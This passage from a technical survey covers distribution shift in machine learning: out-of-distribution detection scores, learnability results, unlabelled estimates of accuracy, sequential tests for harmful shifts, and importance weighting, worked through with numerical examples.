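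The *energy* score, from 2020, is E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f_c(x)), where f_c(x) is the logit for class c. In-distribution inputs should have low energy. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities. For example, the logits (6, 1, 1) and (3, −2, −2) both give a maximum probability of 0.987, but their energies are −6.01 and −3.01.

The *Mahalanobis* score, from 2018, measures distance in the network's feature space. Let e(x) be the features from the layer just before the logits. The analyst computes the mean μ_c of the training features in each class and a covariance matrix Σ for their spread around those means. The score is

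s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

so an input is suspicious if it lies far from every class. The covariance matrix puts distances in proportion to the usual spread. Along a direction with standard deviation 1, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance, but where the standard deviation is 10 it adds only 0.25.

The oldest approach uses a *generative model*, which learns the density p(x) of the inputs and needs no labels. Bishop suggested in 1994 that a system should not make predictions where p(x) is low.

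### When outliers are more likely than the training data

Bishop's suggestion failed badly on images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained the generative model Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the density it assigned to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They report bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower figure means a higher density. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Over 3,072 coordinates, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the average house number had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of the average CIFAR-10 image. A detector that rejected low-density inputs would therefore reject the CIFAR-10 images before the house numbers.

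Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers, so the effect occurs in only one direction. Images of a single colour received the highest densities.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to variance. The two datasets have roughly the same average image, but the house numbers vary less around it. Expanding log p around the shared mean x₀ gives

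E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_Q − Σ_P)],

where Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariances of the training data and the outliers. If the log-density curves downwards from x₀ and the outliers vary less than the training data, the right-hand side is positive. The approximation is crude, and they worked it out fully only for a simplified Glow. But it led to a prediction they could check: fading images towards grey, which reduces their variance, should raise their likelihood, and it did.

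### High density and typical inputs

The same thing happens with a Gaussian. In the running example, the source density at distance r from the origin is proportional to exp(−r²/2), so it is highest at the origin. But the amount of space at distance r grows as r⁹⁹⁹, so the probability of landing at that distance is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹ exp(−r²/2), which peaks at about 31.6. More than 99.9% of source inputs lie between 29 and 34 from the origin. Source inputs practically never fall near the origin, even though the density there is about 10²¹⁷ times the density at a distance of 31.6.

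Outliers with the same mean as the source but half its standard deviation lie about 15.8 from the origin. Practically all of them have a higher density under the source distribution than any source input anyone will see. The house-number images differ from CIFAR-10 in roughly this way.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore proposed rejecting inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Their test accepts a batch of M inputs if

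| (1/M) Σₘ −log p(xₘ) − H | ≤ ε,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data and ε comes from resampling held-out source data. The batch can be a single input, and for the running example the condition then becomes ½ |1,000 − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε. The test succeeded on several of the difficult image pairs, although results for the same pair varied drastically from one generative model to another.

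The table compares three scores on two kinds of outlier, one with the running example's shift δ and the other with half the source's standard deviation.

| Score | AUROC, mean shifted by δ | FPR95 | AUROC, spread halved | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection onto δ | 0.99 | 6% | 0.50 | 100% |
| Density | 0.56 | 92% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Typicality | 0.51 | 94% | 1.00 | 0% |

Comparing 24 inputs from each distribution would reveal a shift that is almost undetectable in a single input, unless the analyst knows its direction. The shift adds only 10 to the input's squared length, which already varies with a standard deviation of 45.

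Whether an input is typical also depends on which quantity the analyst checks. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that typicality is hard to extend beyond simple cases such as independent coordinates. Li and colleagues show that it is ambiguous even for a Gaussian. The origin has an extremely unusual length, but the average of its coordinates is exactly the expected value. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 has a typical length, but the average of its coordinates is more than 31 standard deviations too high.

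One argument against using density to detect outliers is that the decision depends on the ratio p(x | outlier)/p(x), which p(x) alone does not determine. In a one-dimensional example, normal inputs follow N(0, 1), outliers follow N(2, 1), and the model is N(μ, 1). The model fits best at μ = 0, where ranking by density gives an AUROC of about 0.86. As μ goes to minus infinity, the fit gets worse without limit, but the AUROC rises to 0.92 because the density then ranks inputs from left to right, as the true ratio does.

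### What a learner would have to guarantee

All of these scores use only normal data. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask whether any method restricted to such data could be reliable. Their paper extends a 2022 conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*

In their setting, the learner receives n labelled source examples and no outliers. It must choose a predictor from the hypothesis class H that assigns each input either to a known class or to an extra class for outliers. In use, an unknown fraction α of inputs are outliers, so the risk is (1 − α) times the risk on normal inputs plus α times the risk on outliers. OOD detection is *learnable* if some algorithm A satisfies

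E[R_D(A(S)) − inf_{h∈H} R_D(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows,

where S is the training sample and D is any combination of source distribution, outlier distribution and α that the assumptions allow. The bound ε(n) has to be the same for every D.

Without assumptions about the outliers, no learner can be guaranteed to approach the lowest possible error. Suppose there is one normal class and outliers have exactly the same distribution as normal inputs. If the fraction of outliers, α, is 0.1, the best policy is to accept everything, with an error of 0.1. If α = 0.9, the best policy is to reject everything, also with an error of 0.1. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner must accept inputs with the same probability a in both. Its excess error is 0.8(1 − a) in the first case and 0.8a in the second, so it is at least 0.4 in one of them, however large the training set is.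 Fang and colleagues prove that without restrictions on the outliers, learning fails for every hypothesis class that offers more than one way of dividing inputs into normal ones and outliers.

The example relies on α being unknown. AUROC does not depend on α, but a similar theorem holds for it. To see why, suppose that outliers in the running example have a mean shift of length 3.16 in an unknown direction. For each direction, some score achieves an AUROC of 0.99. Averaged over all directions, no score can beat ranking inputs by length, which gives 0.56. Any score a learner chooses therefore does no better than 0.56 for at least one direction, even if the learner knows the source distribution perfectly.

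Outlier detection can remain unlearnable even when outliers never overlap with normal inputs. This happens if the hypothesis class H has finite VC dimension, can flag any given input as an outlier, and sets no limit on how many inputs its predictors accept as normal. Outliers may then appear in any region the source distribution leaves empty, and a class of finite VC dimension cannot represent every possible region of this kind.

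Fang and colleagues also find conditions that do restore it:

- The set of possible inputs is finite, outliers do not overlap with normal inputs, and the network is large enough. Digital images meet the first requirement, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-10 images. With a single normal class, H would need to contain almost every way of dividing them.
- There are finitely many possible source distributions, and for each of them a single predictor is nearly optimal both on normal inputs and on every outlier distribution that might accompany it. In this case the condition is also necessary.
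- Normal inputs and outliers together cover a known region with a density bounded above and below, and some predictor in a class of limited richness separates them perfectly. Any part of the region without normal inputs must then contain outliers, so normal data reveal where the outliers are.
- Outliers always lie more than some fixed distance from every possible normal input, the input space is closed and bounded, and the normal classes are learnable. Rejecting inputs that are far from all training examples then works, given enough examples.

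The last condition is plausible when the task is to tell handwritten digits from photographs of scenery. But in high dimensions, it can take an enormous number of training examples to have one near every normal input. In the running example, distances between inputs hardly reveal the shift.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic. Instead of requiring one bound for every case, they allow *non-uniform* learning, in which the amount of data needed may depend on the case. Several of the negative results then become positive, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases. However, users may not know in advance how much data they need. Non-uniform learning also can't help when outliers are identical to normal inputs, because no amount of data reduces the error there.

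### Classifiers that never learned the difference

The theorems don't establish whether the scores fail on outliers that people meet in practice. Li and colleagues argue that scores based on a classifier do fail on them, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it images of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. Another network, trained to separate cars from trucks, confidently labelled many dogs as trucks.

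Larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. The team tested 14 classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on three sets of outliers. The average FPR95 was 66.5% with maximum softmax probability as the score. On images of objects outside the 1,000 classes, FPR95 was 77% for ResNet-50, a standard network, and 56% for a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data.

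To find out how much information the features contained, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both normal images and outliers, which no real detector could do. Even for the largest network, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below the perfect score of 1. They call this gap irreducible, although a non-linear classifier might reduce it. The Mahalanobis score did worse than the features allowed because it also counted irrelevant directions. Using the outliers to choose the relevant directions raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but directions chosen for one set of outliers made detection worse on others.

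The label can also be uncertain when an input is in distribution. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the classifier's uncertainty about which label to give is justified. When the team compared only these photographs with outliers, the AUROC was around 0.6.

Training on examples of outliers helps if they resemble the ones that turn up later. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as outliers also recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which resembled porcupines, one of its normal classes. *Outlier exposure*, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a broad collection of outliers, improved detection of most new classes. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar classes, which a useful model should still label correctly.

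### Recent benchmark results

New scores continue to bring modest gains. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that a network's loss curves more sharply around outliers than around normal inputs, and that this curvature increases as outliers differ more from the training data. Their detector, FOLD, uses an approximation to the curvature that takes little compute. They report an average AUROC 1.63% higher and an FPR95 2.30% lower than earlier methods. Changing the network in the ImageNet experiments changed FPR95 by 21 percentage points.

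FOLD starts from the matrix of second derivatives of log Σ exp(f_c) with respect to the logits. The trace of this matrix is 1 − Σ p_c², which is close to zero whenever the classifier is nearly certain. If the network confidently labels a dog as a truck, FOLD should therefore still treat the image as in-distribution, unless FOLD's rescaling of the features lowers that confidence.

Benchmark scores can also overstate how well pretrained models detect outliers. Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose suddenly, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed, for models whose pretraining data included the collection the outliers came from.

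Most benchmarks also keep the test distribution fixed. *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer* (Sekeh and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot set up on summer images, whose detector may degrade as the lighting and equipment change. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) addresses such drift in models that combine images and text. It trains the detector to give similar scores to an image and a corrupted copy of it, and reports significantly better results than a method that assumes a static environment. The rejection threshold stays fixed at its initial value, so the method works only if training keeps the scores of normal images stable.

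## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones without labels

Given enough data, a good two-sample test will detect any difference between source and target, however little it matters. If every mean in the running example moved by a thousandth of a standard deviation instead of a tenth, the squared-distance test would still detect the change with about 230,000 inputs from each distribution, although a correctly specified linear model would predict as well as before. By contrast, reversing β would ruin the model without changing the inputs.

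Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose raising an alarm only when the target risk exceeds the source risk by more than a tolerance ε chosen in advance:

R_Q(f) > R_P(f) + ε

A shift that meets this condition is *harmful*, and any other shift is harmless. Someone with target labels can check the condition by counting mistakes. Without labels, any estimate of the error depends on an assumption about the shift.

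### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of a classifier's target accuracy is its average confidence, the mean of its largest softmax probability over the target inputs. This works if the classifier is *calibrated* on the target, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, but networks calibrated on source data seldom stay calibrated on shifted data.

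*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which needs a weaker assumption. ATC uses labelled source data to find a threshold t such that the share of source inputs with confidence below t equals the classifier's source error. It then estimates the target error as the share of target inputs with confidence below t.

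Suppose a classifier gets two of ten held-out source images wrong, and its confidences are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.72 and 0.55. A threshold of 0.75 has two images below it, which matches the number of errors, though they need not be the two images it got wrong. On ten unlabelled target images, the confidences are 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78, 0.71, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.52. Four are below 0.75, so ATC estimates an error of 40%. Subtracting the average confidence from 100% would give an estimate of 22%.

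The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The ATC column uses the entropy of the softmax outputs instead of the largest output. "Disagreement" means training a second copy of the network from a different random start and counting how often the two copies disagree on the target data.

| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
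| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, newly collected images | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 17 classes of living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 17 classes of living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 classes of objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but an average error of 18 points is too large for most decisions about whether to keep using a model. The new subgroups are kinds of animal or object that belong to a known class but were missing from the training data. A network can be confidently wrong about these, as with the dogs that Li and colleagues' network labelled as trucks.

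Garg and colleagues use a toy model to explain when a threshold set on source data still works after a shift. In a numerical example, a reliable feature always points to the correct class, with a strength spread evenly between 1 and 9. A spurious feature of strength 5 points to the correct class for 80% of source inputs and to the wrong class for the rest. The classifier adds the two, and its confidence grows with the size of the total. It is wrong only when the spurious feature is misleading and the reliable one is weaker than 5. This happens for half of the misleading 20%, so the error is 10%. The ATC threshold is a total of size 2, because 10% of source inputs fall below it, matching the error. These are the misleading inputs whose reliable feature is between 3 and 7.

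If the spurious feature misleads for 40% of target inputs, the true error and the estimate both rise to 20%. If it still misleads for 20% but the reliable feature ranges only from 1 to 5, the classifier is wrong about every misleading input. Its error is then 20%, but ATC still estimates 10%.

### Why no estimator works for every shift

Garg and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is unavoidable. Even if we know the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs exactly, we can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if our assumptions leave a single possible rule Q(y|x). To see why in the two-class case, suppose two rules are possible. Consider a classifier that predicts class 1 wherever the first rule makes class 1 more likely than the second rule does, and class 0 elsewhere. This classifier is more accurate under the first rule, but the available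 data are the same under both, so they can't determine its accuracy.

Assuming either covariate shift or label shift leaves only one possible rule for the target labels, but the two assumptions give different rules. For covariate shift, this holds if every target input could also occur in the source. In the influenza example, 1% of patients have flu in July, and the best classifier always predicts "no flu", with an error of 1%. In January, the share of patients with a fever rises from 10.8% to 26%. Under label shift, 20% of patients now have flu, so the classifier's error is 20%. Under covariate shift, a feverish patient still has only an 8% chance of flu, and the error is about 2%. An estimator given only the July records and the January temperatures must give the same answer in both cases.

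### Classifiers trained to disagree

Another approach checks how firmly the source data determine the predictions on the target. If a second classifier can do equally well on the source and still contradict the first one on the target, the source data give little reason to trust either of them there. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built a test called Detectron on this idea. It has four steps:

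1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed model f to predict the correct labels on the source data and anything other than f's answer on the target sample. Contradicting f on the whole target sample earns less than getting one more source input right, so source accuracy comes first.
2. Set aside the target inputs on which the new classifier disagrees with f, and train another on the rest, up to five in all. Record the share of target inputs on which any of them disagreed.
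3. Repeat the procedure 100 times with held-out source samples of the same size in place of the target sample.
4. Raise an alarm if the target share exceeds 95% of the source shares.

A variant compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead of their disagreement rate. The table shows its power with 10 and 50 target inputs, at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Test | New CIFAR-10 images, 10 / 50 | Tissue slides from other hospitals, 10 / 50 | Heart patients from other health systems, 10 / 50 |
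|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on softmax outputs | 7% / 12% | 16% / 87% | 13% / 46% |
| MMD with a trained kernel | 24% / 5% | 42% / 69% | 9% / 27% |
| Source-against-target classifier | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% | 15% / 98% |
| Entropy of an ordinary ensemble | 33% / 68% | 14% / 82% | 13% / 64% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% / 92% | 97% / 100% | 45% / 100% |

The advantage is very large on the tissue slides but within the margin of error on ten CIFAR-10 images. All three shifts reduced the deployed model's accuracy, so these results don't show how often Detectron raises an alarm over a harmless shift. The accompanying theorem gives a condition under which extra disagreement proves that the inputs have shifted, but not that the shift is harmful. It also requires disagreement to be measured on fresh target inputs, whereas the practical test reuses the ones it trained on.

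Detectron assumes covariate shift, so it cannot detect a change in the labelling rule if the inputs stay the same. It can also fail under covariate shift if the models are too simple, as Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the correct label is 1 for x between 0 and 10 and 0 elsewhere, source inputs lie between −5 and 5, and the learner can only choose a cut-off and predict 1 above it. It learns a cut-off near 0. If all target inputs lie between 11 and 15, the model gets them all wrong, but any other cut-off that fits the source gives the same predictions.

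Models that are too flexible cause the opposite problem. In 1,000 dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labels on 500 source inputs and 50 target inputs in general position. The new classifier can contradict f on the whole target sample, but it can do the same on a held-out source sample, so the test has no power. Ginsberg and colleagues saw this happen in networks trained for too long, so they stop training early. Disagreement can also give an upper bound on target error, under assumptions that a later section examines.

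### Shifts in directions to which the model responds

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, compare the direction of a shift with the model's sensitivity. The gradient ∇f(x) shows which small changes to an input would alter the output most, and ∇log p(x) points towards regions where source inputs are denser. For each input they compute

Lf(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x),

where Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f. Under mild conditions, Lf averages zero over the source. Its average over the target is

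E_Q[Lf(x)] = −E_Q[∇f(x) · ∇log w(x)],

where w is the density ratio. A shift contributes to this signal to the extent that it moves inputs in directions that change the model's output.

In the running example, ∇log p(x) = −x. For the linear model f(x) = β·x, the signal is −β·δ, the negative of the change in the model's average prediction. If β has length 1 and points along δ, one target input is enough to detect the shift with 80% power. If β points in a random direction, β·δ is typically about 0.1, and detection takes about 600 inputs.

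However, the linear model's error is σ² whatever the value of β·δ, so the signal can be large even when the shift does no harm. If the true rule reverses and β is perpendicular to δ, the error rises by 4‖β‖² but the signal stays at zero. The method can help decide which shifts to investigate first, but it does not estimate error.

In a small simulation by Kozyra and Reinert, the model's error and the signal were both largest when the data shifted in the direction the model was most sensitive to, while a density score was nearly the same for shifts in every direction. For images, ∇log p has to come from a learned model, such as a diffusion model. Subtracting the signal's average on source data cancels that model's errors when there is no shift, but some bias may remain when there is one.

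### What a few labels buy

Labels avoid most of these difficulties. A single label would distinguish targets A and B from the first section, and the number of labels needed to estimate a fixed model's error doesn't depend on the dimension. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the true risk exceeds the average loss on n random labelled inputs by more than √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) with probability at most α. At 95% confidence, this margin is 12 percentage points for 100 labels and 4 points for 1,000.

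The labelled inputs have to be a random sample of the target, which the cancers in short-term breast-screening records are not.

Labels usually arrive gradually, and the people responsible for a model will want to check its error as new labels come in. A test designed to be run once gives too many false alarms if they repeat it after every label, and a false alarm becomes practically certain if they keep repeating it indefinitely. Podkopaev and Ramdas solve this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with a stated probability.

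A simple one works like a bet. Let Z₁, Z₂, … be independent losses between 0 and 1 with mean μ, and fix a stake b > 0 in advance. Define

W_t = exp( b Σ(Zᵢ − μ) − tb²/8 ).

We can think of W_t as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at fair or unfavourable odds, since its expected value never rises from one loss to the next. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Rearranging W_t < 1/α gives a lower bound that holds for every t at once with probability at least 1 − α:

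μ > average loss so far − ln(1/α)/(bt) − b/8

The test raises an alarm when this lower bound on the target risk exceeds an upper bound on the source risk plus the tolerance ε. If each of the two bounds fails with probability at most 2.5%, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, no matter how often the bounds are checked.

Suppose a model has an error of 10% on 1,000 held-out source inputs. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 14.3% on its source error, and adding a tolerance of 5 points sets the alarm level at 19.3%. If 30% of the model's target predictions are wrong and b = 0.4, the lower bound on the target error passes 19.3% after 162 labels. But the lower bound subtracts b/8, which never shrinks, so it always stays at least 5 points below the observed error, and a target error of 24% might never raise an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use bounds that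 keep tightening as data arrive and that adapt to the variance of the losses. These bounds require only independent inputs and a bounded loss, so the shift can be of any kind.

Of the three corruptions tested on handwritten digits, only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the error by more than the tolerance of 10 points, although it looked like the mildest change to a person. With CIFAR-10 images, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently raised the error by more than the tolerance.

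A long period of low risk before a shift can delay the alarm, because when the distribution changes, the test tracks the average risk since deployment. If the error in the example jumps from 10% to 30% after 1,000 labels, about 870 more must arrive before the average passes 19.3%. Starting a new test at every time step avoids this delay but guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps. For α = 0.05 that is only 20 steps, so α has to be much smaller. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts and shows that its expected delay is shorter for larger increases in risk.

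Prediction-powered methods reduce the number of true labels needed. They use another model's guesses as provisional labels and a few true labels to correct the average error of those guesses. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this approach to monitor the average risk since deployment, again with a controlled false-alarm rate.

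### Changed inputs or a changed rule

A moderate number of target labels can also help explain a drop in accuracy. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts employment from census data. It was correct for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, but only 61% in Maryland. Maryland might have more people whose employment is hard to predict, or people with the same recorded characteristics might have different chances of having a job there.

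The two rules can be compared only on inputs that occur in both places. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where both densities are high. Let r_P(x) be the model's average loss at x under the source rule, and r_Q(x) its average loss under the target rule. Then

R_Q − R_P = (E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q]).

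The first term is the increase in error from harder familiar inputs becoming more common, the second is the increase from the changed rule, and the third is the increase from inputs that are rare or absent in the source. Suppose the source inputs are half type a and half type b, and the target inputs are half type b and half type c. The model's error in the source is 10% on a and 20% on b, and in the target it is 30% on b and 40% on c, so its overall error rises from 15% to 35%. Only type b is shared, so the three terms are 5 points (15% to 20%), 10 points (20% to 30%) and 5 points (30% to 35%).

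Cai and colleagues estimate the terms by training a classifier to separate source from target and using its probabilities to reweight both samples towards S. A source input gets the weight q/(p + q), which never exceeds 1. In the running example, with the densities known, the weighted source sample carries about as much information as an unweighted sample 17% of its size. Other definitions of S give somewhat different numbers, but the team found that its conclusions rarely depended on the choice.

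The terms suggest different repairs. If the first is large, reweighting the training data may be enough. If the second is large, the model needs new target labels or additional features. If the third is large, the model needs labelled examples of the new inputs.

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used this method to find out which cause dominates in tabular data, mainly US census records and traffic data. In 87% of the 169 source-target pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, the changed rule accounted for more than half of the drop (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The table shows some individual cases.

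| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

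Liu and colleagues constructed the last case so that only the inputs shifted. Of the natural shifts they studied, only those over time were mainly due to changes in the inputs. They also found that source accuracy poorly predicted target accuracy when the shift was mainly a change in the rule linking inputs to labels.

Whether a rule has changed depends on which features the data contain. When Liu and colleagues added each person's English proficiency to the data, the drop in accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Much of the apparent change in the rule was therefore a change in an input the model had not seen.

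Covariate shift may be a more plausible assumption for images than for tables. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), this is because people label images consistently from what they see, whereas tables often omit variables that affect the outcome. Methods that rely on the assumption, like Detectron, are therefore easier to justify for photographs than for census records. The mammography studies are a partial exception, because whether a woman has cancer is not always visible in the image.

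### When a new model replaces the old one

Retraining on target data can repair a model for the target and damage it for the source. For example, a hospital might update its model with images from another hospital's new scanners while still using its own old ones. Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, bound the change in source risk when a new model replaces the old one. The bound adds up four quantities:

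- the gap between the old model's training error and its true risk on the source
- the same gap for the new model on the target
- the difference between the two models' training errors, which the team bounds using how far their outputs differ on target inputs and how far the two samples lie apart
- the new model's sensitivity to its inputs, multiplied by the distance between the source and target distributions

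The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that source inputs would have to move for their distribution to match the target's. In the running example it equals the length of δ, 3.16. Estimating it from samples is much harder. Even two samples of 1,000 inputs from the same source distribution are more than 40 apart, because in 1,000 dimensions no input in one sample has a close neighbour in the other. Anjidani and colleagues therefore measure the distance between learned features, using a version of the Wasserstein distance that corrects for this bias.

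The bound assumes covariate shift and a limit on how quickly the loss can change with the input. The team replaces this limit with a high percentile of the gradients they observe, so the computed bound holds only if no input has a steeper gradient. They also combine the difference in outputs and the distance between samples into a simpler score for deciding whether to deploy an update. In their image experiments, the score ranked updates well by how much they changed the source risk. But the bound limits only the size of the change, so a large value could come from an update that improved the model. A hospital that still has labelled images from its old scanners can check whether the update helped or hurt by testing both models on those images.

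## Reweighting training data when only the inputs change

Under covariate shift, *importance weighting* lets labelled source data stand in for target data by weighting each source example in proportion to how much more common its input is in the target than in the source. The weighted estimates are exactly right on average, but in high dimensions a handful of examples can have almost all the weight.

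### Why weighting gives the target risk

Let r(x) be the average loss of a predictor f on inputs equal to x. Under covariate shift, r(x) is the same in source and target. With the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

E_P[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)] = ∫ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · r(x) dx = ∫ q(x) r(x) dx = R_Q(f).

The cancellation requires p(x) > 0 wherever q(x) > 0, because weighting cannot add inputs that never occur in the source. To train a model for the target, the analyst minimises the weighted average (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the source examples.

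In the spam filter example, suppose that 80% of messages in the office mailbox are about work and 20% are private, while at home the shares are reversed. The weights are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for work messages and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for private ones. If the filter misclassifies 5% of work messages and 20% of private ones, its error is 8% at the office and 17% at home. The weighted office error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 20%, which is also 17%.

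### Estimating the weights

Analysts rarely know the density ratio w. They could estimate p and q separately and divide, but Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024) warn in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* that dividing magnifies the errors in both estimates.

A classifier that separates source from target inputs avoids estimating either density. Pool n source inputs and m target inputs, and let c(x) be the probability that an input equal to x came from the target. By Bayes' theorem, c(x)/(1 − c(x)) = m q(x)/(n p(x)), so

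w(x) = (n/m) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

The classifier has to be well calibrated near 1, where small errors in its output c change the weight most. With equal numbers of training and test samples, raising c from 0.99 to 0.995 increases the weight from 99 to 199.

Least squares is another option. Since E_P[f w] = E_Q[f], the average squared error of a candidate f is

E_P[(f − w)²] = E_P[f²] − 2 E_Q[f] + E_P[w²].

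The last term does not depend on f, and unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the other two. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, prove that neural networks trained with either kind of loss can estimate w at nearly the best possible rate, even if w has no upper limit. They assume that very large weights are exponentially rare. The running example does not satisfy this assumption because log w is Gaussian, which makes large weights too common.

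The weights in that example are hard to estimate even for an analyst who knows almost everything about the two distributions. Suppose the analyst knows that both are Gaussian with identity covariance and that the source mean is zero, and estimates δ by averaging 10,000 target inputs. The error in each coordinate is only about 0.01, but the errors in 1,000 coordinates together form a vector of length about 0.32. The estimate of log w for a source input is then typically off by about 0.32, and the weight by a factor of about 1.4.

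Kato and colleagues reduce the damage with a *doubly robust* method. It first trains a flexible regression model on source data to predict the labels of target inputs, so the weights are needed only to correct the errors in those predictions. The result converges to the right answer if either the weights or the predictions converge to their correct values, though the theory assumes that w has an upper limit.

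### What the weights cost

Unequal weights waste data. If all losses have the same variance s², their weighted average has variance s² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)². An unweighted average of k losses has variance s²/k, so the *effective sample size* is

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ² ≈ n/E_P[w²].

The approximation holds for large samples because the weights average 1. In the spam example, E_P[w²] = 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 16 = 3.25, so 1,000 office messages carry about as much information as 308 unweighted ones.

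In the running example w(x) = exp(δ·x − 5), and δ·x is Gaussian under the source with variance ‖δ‖² = 10. Therefore

E_P[w²] = E_P[exp(2δ·x − 10)] = exp(20 − 10) = exp(10) ≈ 22,000,

and 22,000 source examples are worth about one. Each coordinate on its own is harmless, since it multiplies the second moment by only exp(0.01), or about 1.01. But a thousand such factors multiply to 22,000, and two thousand would give 485 million.

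With a sample of this size, the estimated effective sample size can be much too high. Half of all target inputs lie beyond 3.16 standard deviations in the direction of δ, but only about 17 of 22,000 source inputs do. The inputs that contribute most to E_P[w²] lie twice as far out, where only about one source input in eight billion falls. Most samples contain none of these, so the formula (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ² typically gives an effective sample size of around 45. A low estimate is a reliable warning, but a moderate one may only mean that the sample is missing the inputs with the largest weights.

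Cortes, Mansour and Mohri describe the same problem in one dimension in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*. If the means of two Gaussians are far enough apart relative to the logarithm of the sample size, nearly every sample contains only points with negligible weights. Dividing the weights by their sum makes them add up to one, but the largest weight then dominates the others.

A common compromise is to use w^a with a between 0 and 1. In the running example, a = ½ raises the effective sample size from 0.0045% of the source sample to about 8%. The weighted data then represent a Gaussian centred at δ/2, so the estimate is usable, but it is for a distribution halfway to the target.

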